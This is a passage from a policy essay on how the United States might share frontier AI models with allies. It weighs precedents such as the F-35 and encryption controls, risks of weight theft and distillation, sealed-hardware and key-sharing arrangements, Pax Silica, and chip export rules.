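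But Britain started with unusual advantages. Its scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project, and its government was willing to pay for a bomb through years of post-war austerity. A country with no large data centre and no experience of training frontier models could spend heavily and still fall short of "substantial progress". Renewed cooperation also tied Britain more closely to the United States. From the 1960s it bought American missiles for its nuclear submarines, and it still draws them from a shared American stock.

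### What Joint Strike Fighter partners bought

The F-35, or Joint Strike Fighter, is a closer precedent for AI because it depends heavily on software. Eight allies joined the United States in paying for its development, and Washington sorted them into levels by contribution. Britain, the only Level 1 partner, paid about $2 billion. At Level 2, Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands about $800 million. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey each paid roughly $110 million to $200 million for Level 3.

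Partners at a higher level had more say over what the aircraft should do and more posts in the programme office, but they did not get the source code. Without this readable form of the software, a partner cannot freely change how the aircraft works. Britain threatened to pull out over access to technology in 2006 and settled for assurances that it could operate and maintain the aircraft independently. In 2009 an American programme official told Reuters that no partner would receive the code. Israel, which was outside the three levels, still won permission to install some of its own electronic systems, so bargaining outside the formal scheme could matter as much as rank within it.

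Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme shows how the patron can enforce such an arrangement. Turkey was making more than 900 parts for the aircraft when it took delivery of a Russian air-defence system in July 2019. American officials feared that the system's radars would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35, and they removed Turkey from the programme within days. The Pentagon estimated that finding new suppliers would cost $500 million to $600 million, and it kept buying some Turkish parts for several more years. Making essential parts delayed Turkish companies' loss of business but did not keep Turkey in the programme.

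An AI partnership could easily work the same way, with paying allies getting earlier access and a say in testing while the developer keeps the weights.

### A small club or wide sales

In 2024 the dispute over how widely to share American AI was still fairly new. A Carnegie Endowment article from that December, drawing on dozens of interviews, describes one camp that wants "control" and another that wants "diffusion". The control camp would limit the most advanced technology to a small group: Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States, and suppliers such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the UAE.

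The case for a club assumes that AI will soon be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 memo that AI could transform military and economic power within a few years. If he is right, even a short lead is very valuable, and a leading power gives up a lot by sharing it. Recent results on simulated cyberattacks support the claim that capabilities are rising fast, but they do not show how long a lead lasts or what a government could do with it.

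Another premise is that every recipient adds risk. Physical access to a data centre makes theft easier, and a host government could seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. A government could also use infiltrators, as Saudi Arabia did when its agents took sensitive information from Twitter in 2014 and 2015. The evidence for this premise is good, but it justifies some exclusions more than others. Suppose each holder of a model's weights has an independent 5% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is then 23% with five holders, 40% with ten and 72% with twenty-five. The first holder adds 5 percentage points of risk, while the twenty-sixth adds only 1.4. Excluding a country therefore reduces risk most when very few others hold the weights, and less when every close ally already has them.

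Supporters of control also expect more competitors to make the race more dangerous, because each would have a reason to cut corners on safety. That is plausible, but nobody has seen a race among four or five AI powers. The argument also applies only to newcomers that would train frontier models, not to users such as a hospital network that rents access to one.

Their remaining premise is that excluded countries cannot get chips or models elsewhere. This was largely true of chips in 2024, when China could not make enough for itself, and Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output suggests that it still is. It is no longer true of models, because anyone can download a capable Chinese one, although most of the chips to run it come from American designers. The United States therefore has a much stronger position in chips than in models, and a policy that treats both alike will be wrong for one of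 them.

The other camp argues that exclusion creates competitors. The Carnegie Endowment article cites American restrictions on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow. It also says that Saudi Arabia, facing limits on American chips, expanded its ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. The timing fits the argument, but Saudi Arabia is rich enough that it might have invested in Chinese AI anyway.

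After the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. In the same article, Emily Weinstein, another former Commerce official, compared China's offer of cheap models and infrastructure to the way Huawei had sold telephone networks. These are informed forecasts, and nobody has yet counted how many allied organisations have switched.

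Supporters of diffusion also assume that whoever sells first keeps the customer. This is convincing for data centres and cloud services, which are expensive to move, but less so for models, because a company that uses several through similar interfaces can change supplier quickly. Some supporters add that AI systems carry their makers' political values abroad. Chinese models follow official positions on subjects such as Taiwan, but it is much less clear that using one changes a country's politics.

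Much of the disagreement is about timing. People who expect a sudden breakthrough want to protect the lead, while those who expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, care more about market share. A government that is unsure can reasonably sell chips and ordinary models widely while restricting the most dangerous capabilities. American policy in 2026 looked something like this, though hardly by design. The administration courted India, Qatar and the UAE as supply-chain partners, although those who favor tight controls would have excluded them. In June it also cut off access to two frontier models for its closest allies, the countries nearly everyone would have included.

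### What the United States asks in return

Carnegie's third position, "leverage", is to trade access for concessions. It comes closest to what the Trump administration now offers allies. In a speech that the Hudson Institute published, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs much of this policy, said he wants American-led systems to become "the global default" and warned that opponents use dependency "as a leash". Allies have the same worry about depending on the United States.

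The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is the part of the policy that promotes sales. American companies put together packages of chips, models and tools that foreign customers can use straight away. According to the Axios article *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, the companies selected receive faster export licence reviews, priority for federal credit, help from American diplomats and coordination among government agencies. Applications were due by 30 June 2026.

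These benefits all go to the seller. A foreign buyer may get its chips sooner and on better credit, but none of the benefits protects it from a later withdrawal. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said the order against Anthropic showed that decision-makers no longer considered the programme's strategy relevant. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, thought the order might be a one-off and that joining the programme still made sense if companies planned for losing part of their package. Foreign buyers would have to plan for similar losses.

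Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", is the diplomatic side. Seven countries founded it in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. The table shows how membership grew.

| When | Who joined |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
| January–February 2026 | India, Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
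| March–May 2026 | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden |
| June 2026 | European Union, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal |
| July–August 2026 | Italy |

Published counts of Pax Silica's members differ slightly. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gives Helberg's figure of 22 signatories for late June, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, although other lists treat Taiwan as an observer. Thirty-five countries, some of them also Pax Silica members, signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. Canada has not joined Pax Silica, although it is one of the closest American allies.

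Membership imposes very few obligations. The *Pax Silica Declaration* is not binding, and its signatories mostly affirm, encourage or seek things rather than promise them. They support cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each government still decides its own export controls. They "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but the declaration sets no minimum supply, no notice period before a cut-off and no procedure for complaints. It contains nothing an ally could invoke against another order like the one in June.

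On 15 November 2026 ten members went a little further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, called protecting them a shared task and proposed five working groups, on subjects ranging from AI adoption to security. The declaration covers protecting the chip supply chain, but neither the EU nor the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, signed it. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the following six months, so any results would come in 2027.

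The funding is also uncertain. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), by Bureaucracy Times, a little-known news site that searched public spending records, reports that the State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. The site could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo in Panama, and closed applications eight days later. By mid-November the site had found no confirmed winner, though it noted that it may have missed one. Bean, who supports the initiative, wrote that it had produced few tangible results so far, among them a training scheme with Stanford University, and called for concrete investments by its first anniversary.

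What Washington asks of its partners is easier to identify than what it gives in return, and it varies by country. GovConExec's *Norway Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* reports that Helberg pointed to Norway's sovereign wealth fund and critical minerals when the country joined. The Philippines is to provide land for a 4,000-acre industrial zone. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency in charge of the site, said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for diplomatic immunity for its staff, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. Either way, the dispute was over who would have authority on Philippine soil, the kind of autonomy Morrow expected junior allies to trade for security.

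Allies have continued to hedge after joining Pax Silica. The European Commission signed in June, while the restrictions on Anthropic's models were still in force, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's own "tech sovereignty". Helberg has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that European legislation was not up for negotiation. It also reports that an executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere described governments as joining Pax Silica, working with American suppliers where possible and building other options to cover the gaps. This is sensible for a country that gives up little by signing, because it can take part in the discussions and still pay for alternatives.

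### What allies can refuse to supply

Some allies also make things that the United States cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to move data quickly, and the American company Micron is the only other large producer. Japanese companies dominate the markets for several chemicals and coating tools used in chip production. If one of these suppliers stopped deliveries, American AI companies would soon have trouble expanding.

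In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht argues that this mutual dependence could be a sounder basis for alliances than shared values. He reasons that changes of government can weaken a commitment based on values, but an American president of either party will still need Dutch machines. In the inequality, a chokepoint adds a risk to refusing, because an ally denied a model might withhold something in return. The patron then has more reason to share, even if nothing else changes.

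The threat is harder to use than it looks. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a legal claim over their export. Memory makers depend on American customers for much of their income, and a South Korean government would hesitate to pressure the country that helps defend it against North Korea. The two sides can also hurt each other at different speeds. An ally can lose access to a hosted model at once, whereas a factory that stops receiving new lithography machines can keep using its old ones. A halt in memory deliveries would hurt sooner, probably within months, once buyers had used up their stocks.

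The United States can also retaliate outside technology. Leicht writes that in December 2025 it reportedly halted work on a technology agreement with Britain, apparently to win concessions on unrelated trade and foreign policy issues. A junior ally therefore has to weigh its chokepoint against everything the United States could withdraw, from tariff relief to troops. That comparison favours the United States in almost every case, so chokepoints are more useful for making a refusal to share more damaging to the United States than for forcing it to share.

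Allies may also lose their leverage. Leicht points out that the United States is trying to bring home the same industries that it asks its allies to contribute. A Dutch or South Korean government might therefore hesitate to expand production for a customer that plans to replace it, or to share know-how that would make replacement easier. SK Hynix is already building a plant in Indiana to package advanced memory for AI chips. The plant brings South Korea goodwill and a stake in the American market, but Seoul can no longer threaten to withhold the production steps that move to the United States.

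## How easy copying changes the decision

South Korea's memory factories give it leverage because another country would need years to build its own. A finished AI model gives its owner leverage only as long as nobody else has the weights. Misjudging one recipient can therefore do permanent damage, which is much less true of aircraft or chips.

### Aircraft, chips and weights

| | Fighter aircraft | AI chip | Weights |
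|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a second copy | Tens of millions of dollars, about as much as the first | Tens of thousands of dollars, from one of very few factories | A hard disk and some time on a fast network |
| Recall | Difficult, but the supplier can ground the aircraft by withholding parts | Difficult, and the chip keeps working | Nobody can verify that every copy is gone |
| Spare parts and support | Constant | Occasional repairs and software updates | None, apart from newer versions |
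| Traceability | Serial numbers, and too large to hide for long | Serial numbers, but small enough to smuggle | Identical copies, though a hidden mark may show whose copy leaked |

A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each fill one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can move in about 13 minutes. Kimi K3 would take 37 minutes on the same line. A supplier can slow copying by limiting how fast data leaves its systems. At 10 megabits per second, copying the same terabyte would take more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice.

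Iran's F-14s show that withholding spare parts can limit a country's use of an aircraft without ending it. Iran received 79 of the American fighters before its 1979 revolution, after which the United States stopped supplying parts. Iran kept some flying for decades with smuggled parts, home-made parts and parts taken from its grounded F-14s, though many stood idle. After the US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had many of them shredded to keep their parts out of Iranian hands. By contrast, a government cut off after receiving an AI model's weights could keep running as many copies as its chips allowed.

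### How a capability gets out

Theft of weights is hard to measure, because the thief takes a copy and the developer still has the original. In a 2024 RAND study of how to prevent it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a model's weights and defined five levels of security, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The lowest level is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to stop the best intelligence services working at full effort. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most laboratories at level 2 or 3 and estimated that level 5 could take five years of research. That is one undated opinion, but the laboratories have not claimed much more for themselves. Anthropic strengthened its protection in May 2025 by limiting how much data could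 leave its systems, but it did not commit in its safety policy to stopping a state that specifically targeted the company. A patron that refuses to put weights in an allied data centre for fear of Chinese intelligence should ask whether the American data centre would keep the same people out.

People take know-how with them when they leave. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Much of this movement is legal, though, because engineers who change jobs remember what worked. RAND calls such knowledge "algorithmic insights" and considers it harder to protect than weights because it is so spread out, but believes practical measures can reduce the risk substantially. Allied engineers who help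 train a model will learn a good deal about how to train the next one, regardless of the contract's terms on the weights.

Recipients also pass weights on. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had marked that copy, which helps a company trace a leak but does not bring the weights back. An allied government may sincerely promise not to share a model further, but every contractor and administrator with access to the file also has to keep that promise.

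### Distillation through hosted access

Even if a supplier does not share its model's weights, a rival can use the model's answers for distillation, which means training another model on them. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

Most of the evidence comes from the American laboratories. In February 2026, OpenAI told members of Congress that it saw signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models (Defense One, 2026). The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described over 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and three Chinese companies, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had traced further campaigns to seven companies. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026)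 attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Smaller campaigns by Zhipu and Xiaomi bring the total to about 190 million, almost twelve times the February figure. Better detection may account for some of the increase.

These counts do not show how much the Chinese models gained. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, makes the boldest claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. But it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. A later version of a DeepSeek model might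 explain the mismatch. China's commerce ministry rejected the whole accusation as groundless and called distillation a common, neutral technique, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions against the Chinese laboratories, but acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one of them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found distillation in mainstream industrial use. Its report, carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, adds that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. An April 2026 White House memo also said that the copies fall short of the originals,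 but that they sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Distillation probably gives a rival selected skills cheaply but leaves it somewhat behind.

Suppliers can reduce this leak without closing the service. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the company's false-alarm rate as less than 0.1%, so few honest customers should lose access by mistake. Anthropic measured both figures itself. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company also says it turned away significant revenue, which makes its claims a little more credible and shows why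 another company might hesitate to do the same.

A rival can also move to an easier target. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on copying Fable, then Anthropic's best generally available model, because the safeguards spoiled the results. It says Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American laboratory's leading model, whose protections it judged weaker. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* describes a similar shift towards OpenAI after Anthropic's latest changes, but no public technical evidence confirms it. The article also reports that on 30 September OpenAI disclosed a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation.

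Allied countries are involved even if they don't want to be. In one Moonshot campaign, most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Blocking access from China is not enough, and blocking Singapore and Japan would cut off customers the United States wants to keep. According to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats in April to warn foreign governments about three of the Chinese companies. Washington will also need allies' help to shut down the networks that provide fraudulent accounts outside China.

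By September, however, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. Giving a few vetted Japanese cyber-defence teams access would therefore add little to the risk of distillation, which comes mostly from services open to anyone with a payment card. That risk is a weak reason to refuse an allied government, though it is a good reason to check who the customers are.

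### One site or eighteen

If the supplier places weights on allied soil, each additional site gives thieves another target. The earlier calculation for holders of weights also applies to sites. If each site independently has a 2% chance of a theft in any year, the chance of at least one theft that year across n sites is 1 − 0.98^n.

| Sites | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in three years |
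|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 26.1% |
| 18 | 30.5% | 66.4% |

Eighteen sites would mean one for each ally that the Biden administration had planned to give the easiest access to chips. The 2% is invented, and the real figure could be ten times higher or lower.

Real sites would not be independent, because most would run the same software on the same kind of chip, and one flaw could expose them all. Thefts would then come in clusters, with more years without a theft than the formula predicts and a few years with many. For weights, this lowers the overall risk, because the first theft does nearly all the damage. In the extreme case, where either every site fails or none does, eighteen sites carry the same risk as one.

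Unequal security does more harm. If one of the eighteen sites has a 20% chance of a theft and the others keep their 2%, the yearly risk of at least one theft rises from 30.5% to 43.3%. It may rise further if thieves learn which site is weakest and concentrate on it. Good security allows more sites for the same risk. Eighteen sites with a 0.5% risk each have a combined risk of 8.6%, lower than five sites at 2%. A patron that insists on high standards can therefore include more allies than one that only limits their number.

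The supplier also rarely starts from a single site. Large developers already run their models in several data centres, often on machines owned by different cloud firms. Adding an allied site to five existing ones raises the yearly risk by only 1.8 percentage points, from 9.6% to 11.4%.

### Protection from copying or protection from a cut-off

Hosted access protects the supplier from copying, but the ally can lose access during a political quarrel or if an undersea cable is cut. If the supplier hands over the weights, the ally can keep working through either event, but the supplier can no longer prevent copying or misuse. Goodwill alone cannot remove this conflict, because the control that lets a supplier block a thief also lets it block an ally.

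Several arrangements try to give each side part of what it wants. One is to put the model's weights in sealed hardware on allied soil. The supplier encrypts the weights, and the hardware decrypts them only inside protected memory, so its operators can use the model but cannot read the weights. Google already sells its Gemini models to run on machines in a customer's own data centre, including those with no outside connection.

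The less often sealed hardware needs new permission from the supplier, the better it protects the ally from a cut-off. If it needs permission every 30 days, a cut-off takes effect within a month. With yearly permission, an ally that loses the supplier's support at a random moment has six months, on average, to find a replacement. If the permission never expires, the ally loses only later versions in a cut-off, but the supplier has no way to end misuse.

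The supplier also has to trust that the seal will hold. A host government can spend as long as it likes trying to break into the machine, and academic researchers showed in 2025 that physical access could defeat several widely used designs. The supplier also cannot see who is using a disconnected machine. Anthropic detects distillation partly by looking for suspicious patterns across many accounts, which it could not do on a sealed machine in Seoul. The ally would have to monitor use itself, and the supplier would have to trust its reports.

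Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds a copy of the weights and gives it to the ally if a stated event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or a withdrawal without notice. Businesses have long used escrow to protect themselves against the failure of a software supplier. It is less useful against a government order. An escrow agent in the United States would have to obey the order too, and sending the weights to an agent in Switzerland could itself require American permission. Escrow may also be slow. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026 and had already reversed the ban on Fable 5 by 1 July, when *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) discussed the episode. A dispute over whether the ally had a right to its copy could easily have lasted longer.

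Joint control of keys has a military precedent. From the late 1950s until 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles that needed two keys. A British officer turned one to launch the missile and an American officer turned the other to arm the warhead, so either government could prevent a strike. For AI, this arrangement would let the supplier prevent unauthorised copying and help against entrapment by letting the ally block uses it opposes. But it would not protect the ally from abandonment, because the ally would lose the model whenever the supplier refused to turn its key.

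A scheme in which any two of three keys are enough to run the model would serve the ally better. If the United States, Japan and Australia each held one, Japan could keep the model running against American wishes, but only if Australia were willing to defy the United States, on which it also depends. The United States would have to agree in advance that two allies could outvote it, and would probably want something valuable in return, perhaps a guaranteed supply of lithography machines or memory chips.

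| Arrangement | If the supplier withdraws | Protection against copying |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The service stops at once | Strong for weights, partial against distillation |
| Sealed hardware with yearly permission | The service continues until the permission expires | Good, unless the host breaks the seal |
| Escrow | The service stops until the agent releases the copy | Good before release, none afterwards |
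| Two keys, both required | The service stops | Good, unless someone breaks the hardware |
| Any two of three keys | The service continues if the third party agrees | Depends on the ally and the third party as well |
| Weights handed over | The service continues | None |

For close allies, sealed hardware with a long-term permission looks like the best of these options, because access would end on a date a ministry can plan around instead of suddenly. A determined host might be able to steal the weights, so this option suits Japan or Britain better than a country whose loyalty is in doubt.

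The patron can reduce its risk by putting slightly older models in the sealed machines. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. If that lag persists, weights that leak five months after release would advance China by roughly two months. The American lead may be larger than average in specific skills such as hacking, and a leak to criminals could do harm long after China had caught up. Still, much defensive work does not need the newest model, so the ally would give up less than the patron gained in safety.

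### Copies still need chips

Running a stolen model takes scarce hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding one terabyte of weights takes 13 of them, which cost several hundred thousand dollars. Offering the model to millions of people takes many thousands more chips. Chip shortages therefore limit a thief that threatens American revenue by competing with American companies much more than one that wants to search a single power company's network for weaknesses. An ally worried about cyberattacks has more reason to fear the second kind of thief.

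The shortage also limits distillation. Anthropic argues that extracting a model's abilities on a large scale requires advanced chips, so chip controls remain useful even when rivals copy models. Reuters found that Chinese developers value distillation because the resulting smaller models cost less to run. These claims are compatible because a distiller still needs chips, though fewer than a developer starting from nothing.

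Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that controlling chips alone is no longer enough. It recommends also limiting the compute used for training, who may query a model and who may rent cloud capacity. Allies would have to apply these limits together, since evasion tends to happen through gaps between national rules. This is a reasonable plan for keeping adversaries out, but it does little for an ally that fears American unpredictability. Chatham House recognises this and advises middle powers to be careful about entrusting their security to AI systems they do not control.

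A shortage of computing power can also limit access for friends. In April 2026 the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, to about 70 more companies. Around 50 organisations already had it. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the model raised security concerns, but officials also thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. They feared that more users could limit the government's own access. Anthropic had signed deals for more capacity, but it would take time to arrive.

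If the report is right, a trustworthy customer could still be refused for lack of computing capacity. A Japanese bank might pass every security check and then have to wait behind an American agency. The inequality for the patron's decision needs another term on the right-hand side, the value of the capacity that the ally would use.

Hosted users compete for the supplier's machines, whereas an ally that runs a sealed copy on its own machines leaves the supplier's free for other work. This favours sealed hardware in countries that already have suitable chips. The advantage is smaller if the ally must first buy new chips, because those are also in demand at American data centres. An ally with spare computing capacity therefore has something to offer in negotiations over access, even if it has no model of its own.

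### What happened to encryption controls

The United States has tried to control copyable software before and eventually gave up. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only versions with keys of 40 bits or fewer. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough that in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found the key to an encrypted message in about eight days with ordinary research computers.

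By then, people outside the United States could easily get stronger software. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released the encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996. Supporters also published its source code as a book, which the rules did not stop, and volunteers in Europe later scanned printed code back into computers. In January 2000 the government lifted most restrictions on ordinary commercial products.

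The American government had also tried sealed hardware with its Clipper chip, announced in 1993. The tamper-resistant chip offered strong encryption, and two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a product whose messages the government could decrypt, few Americans wanted it either, and the plan collapsed within a few years. Sealed AI hardware would meet the same resistance if only American agencies held its keys.

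Controls on frontier models start from a stronger position than encryption controls did. A capable mathematician with a computer could write a good encryption program using public methods, whereas training a frontier model takes a large data centre and a team that knows how to use it. Even encryption controls had some effect while they lasted, since much of the ordinary software sold abroad in the 1990s had weak encryption. A control that delays a rival by two years may be worth having even if it later fails.

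The precedent fits open-weight models much better. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of drawing on American models' hacking skills for GLM-5.3, which The Tribune reports a US government centre judged the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. If both claims are right, some of the hacking ability that American companies guarded is now available to anyone with enough chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among its leading models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the figure is weak evidence of what ministries and banks do. Much of the growth must also have come before the June cut-off.

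The weak export versions undermined security long after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers, including American ones, still accepted the old export-grade encryption, which left their users' connections open to attack. Washington could repeat the mistake by giving allies deliberately weaker models for cyber defence. Allied armed forces and their contractors share networks, so an intruder who breaks into a poorly defended Japanese supplier may then reach an American one.

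## Rules on chips and data centres for allied countries

Someone has to make, ship, install and power every AI chip, so a government that allows chip exports can regulate how many leave, where they go, which companies own or run them, and who uses them once they are installed. Use is the hardest to check, because a rack of processors in Kuala Lumpur looks the same whether the tenant is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI laboratory.

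The United States has tried three designs since January 2025.

| | How much | Where | In whose hands | For whose use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Caps for most countries | Three groups of countries | Larger quotas for approved data-centre operators | Limits on training large models for Chinese customers |
| Gulf agreements, from May 2025 | Negotiated totals, licensed in batches | The UAE and Saudi Arabia | American cloud firms and a few named local companies | Conditions attached to each licence |
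| Remote access rule, November 2026 | No national caps | Licences for five more countries | Easier terms there for American-owned companies | Licences for data centres with large Chinese customers |

For the patron, a good design lets few chips reach adversaries and preserves some of the patron's bargaining power for later. Its benefits should also outweigh the loss of goodwill among allies.

### Three groups of countries

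The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the rule's starting point as a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. The rule also required a licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not for open-weight models.

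Exceptions to the licence requirement sorted countries into three groups. Export Compliance Daily lists the 18 that could buy chips almost freely. Ten were the EU members Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Licence applications for arms-embargoed countries and Macau were likely to be refused. The rule capped what more than a hundred other countries could buy.

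The caps used total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in American export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A country in the middle group had an allowance of 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, enough for about 49,900 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a TPP of 54,000 for Nvidia's newer B300, so the same allowance would have covered only about 14,600 of those chips.

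A government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could double its national cap. Any company could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without the chips counting toward the cap. According to JD Supra, the exporter had to notify BIS before shipping 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, under this exception.

Large data-centre operators could apply for a separate authorisation. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), companies from the United States and the 18 favoured countries could get a "universal" authorisation, which limited where they put their computing power. Companies from the middle group could get only a "national" one, which limited volume. An American cloud firm had to keep at least half of its AI compute at home and could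 place no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. For a middle-group country like Poland, 7% of Microsoft's compute is a large amount, so Poland could have hosted large data centres under the rule but would have had more trouble owning them.

### A line through NATO

Only 13 of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States, were in the favoured group. The other 19 included Poland, Romania, Greece, Portugal and all three Baltic states. Ten of the EU's 27 members were in the group. Ireland had free access although it is not in NATO, while Poland lacked it despite spending a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member.

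The United States seems to have chosen the countries on its list more for their place in the chip and AI industries and their record of controlling re-exports than for their military ties. That is a defensible way to decide who may hold sensitive hardware. But governments that count on American troops, such as Poland's and Estonia's, will read any American list of trusted countries as a ranking of allies, whatever the officials intended.

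Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day of the announcement, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy chips without limits. Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, also protested. The split was also awkward in practice because goods circulate freely inside the EU. A German company would have needed American permission to move its own servers from Munich to Prague, even though this is routine under European law. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would start looking elsewhere for their AI infrastructure.

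In principle, the rule was a strong barrier to leakage, since a capped country can pass on only the chips it has. The exception for small orders weakened it, because ten shell companies could together have imported 17,000 H100s a year. Washington would also have kept a lot of leverage, because every growing country would have asked it for a larger allowance. But the rule lost goodwill in central Europe for little benefit, since capping countries such as Portugal did nothing about the main reported route for leakage. *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, an analysis by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, quotes an adviser to AI companies who notes that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the previous two years had passed through Southeast Asia.

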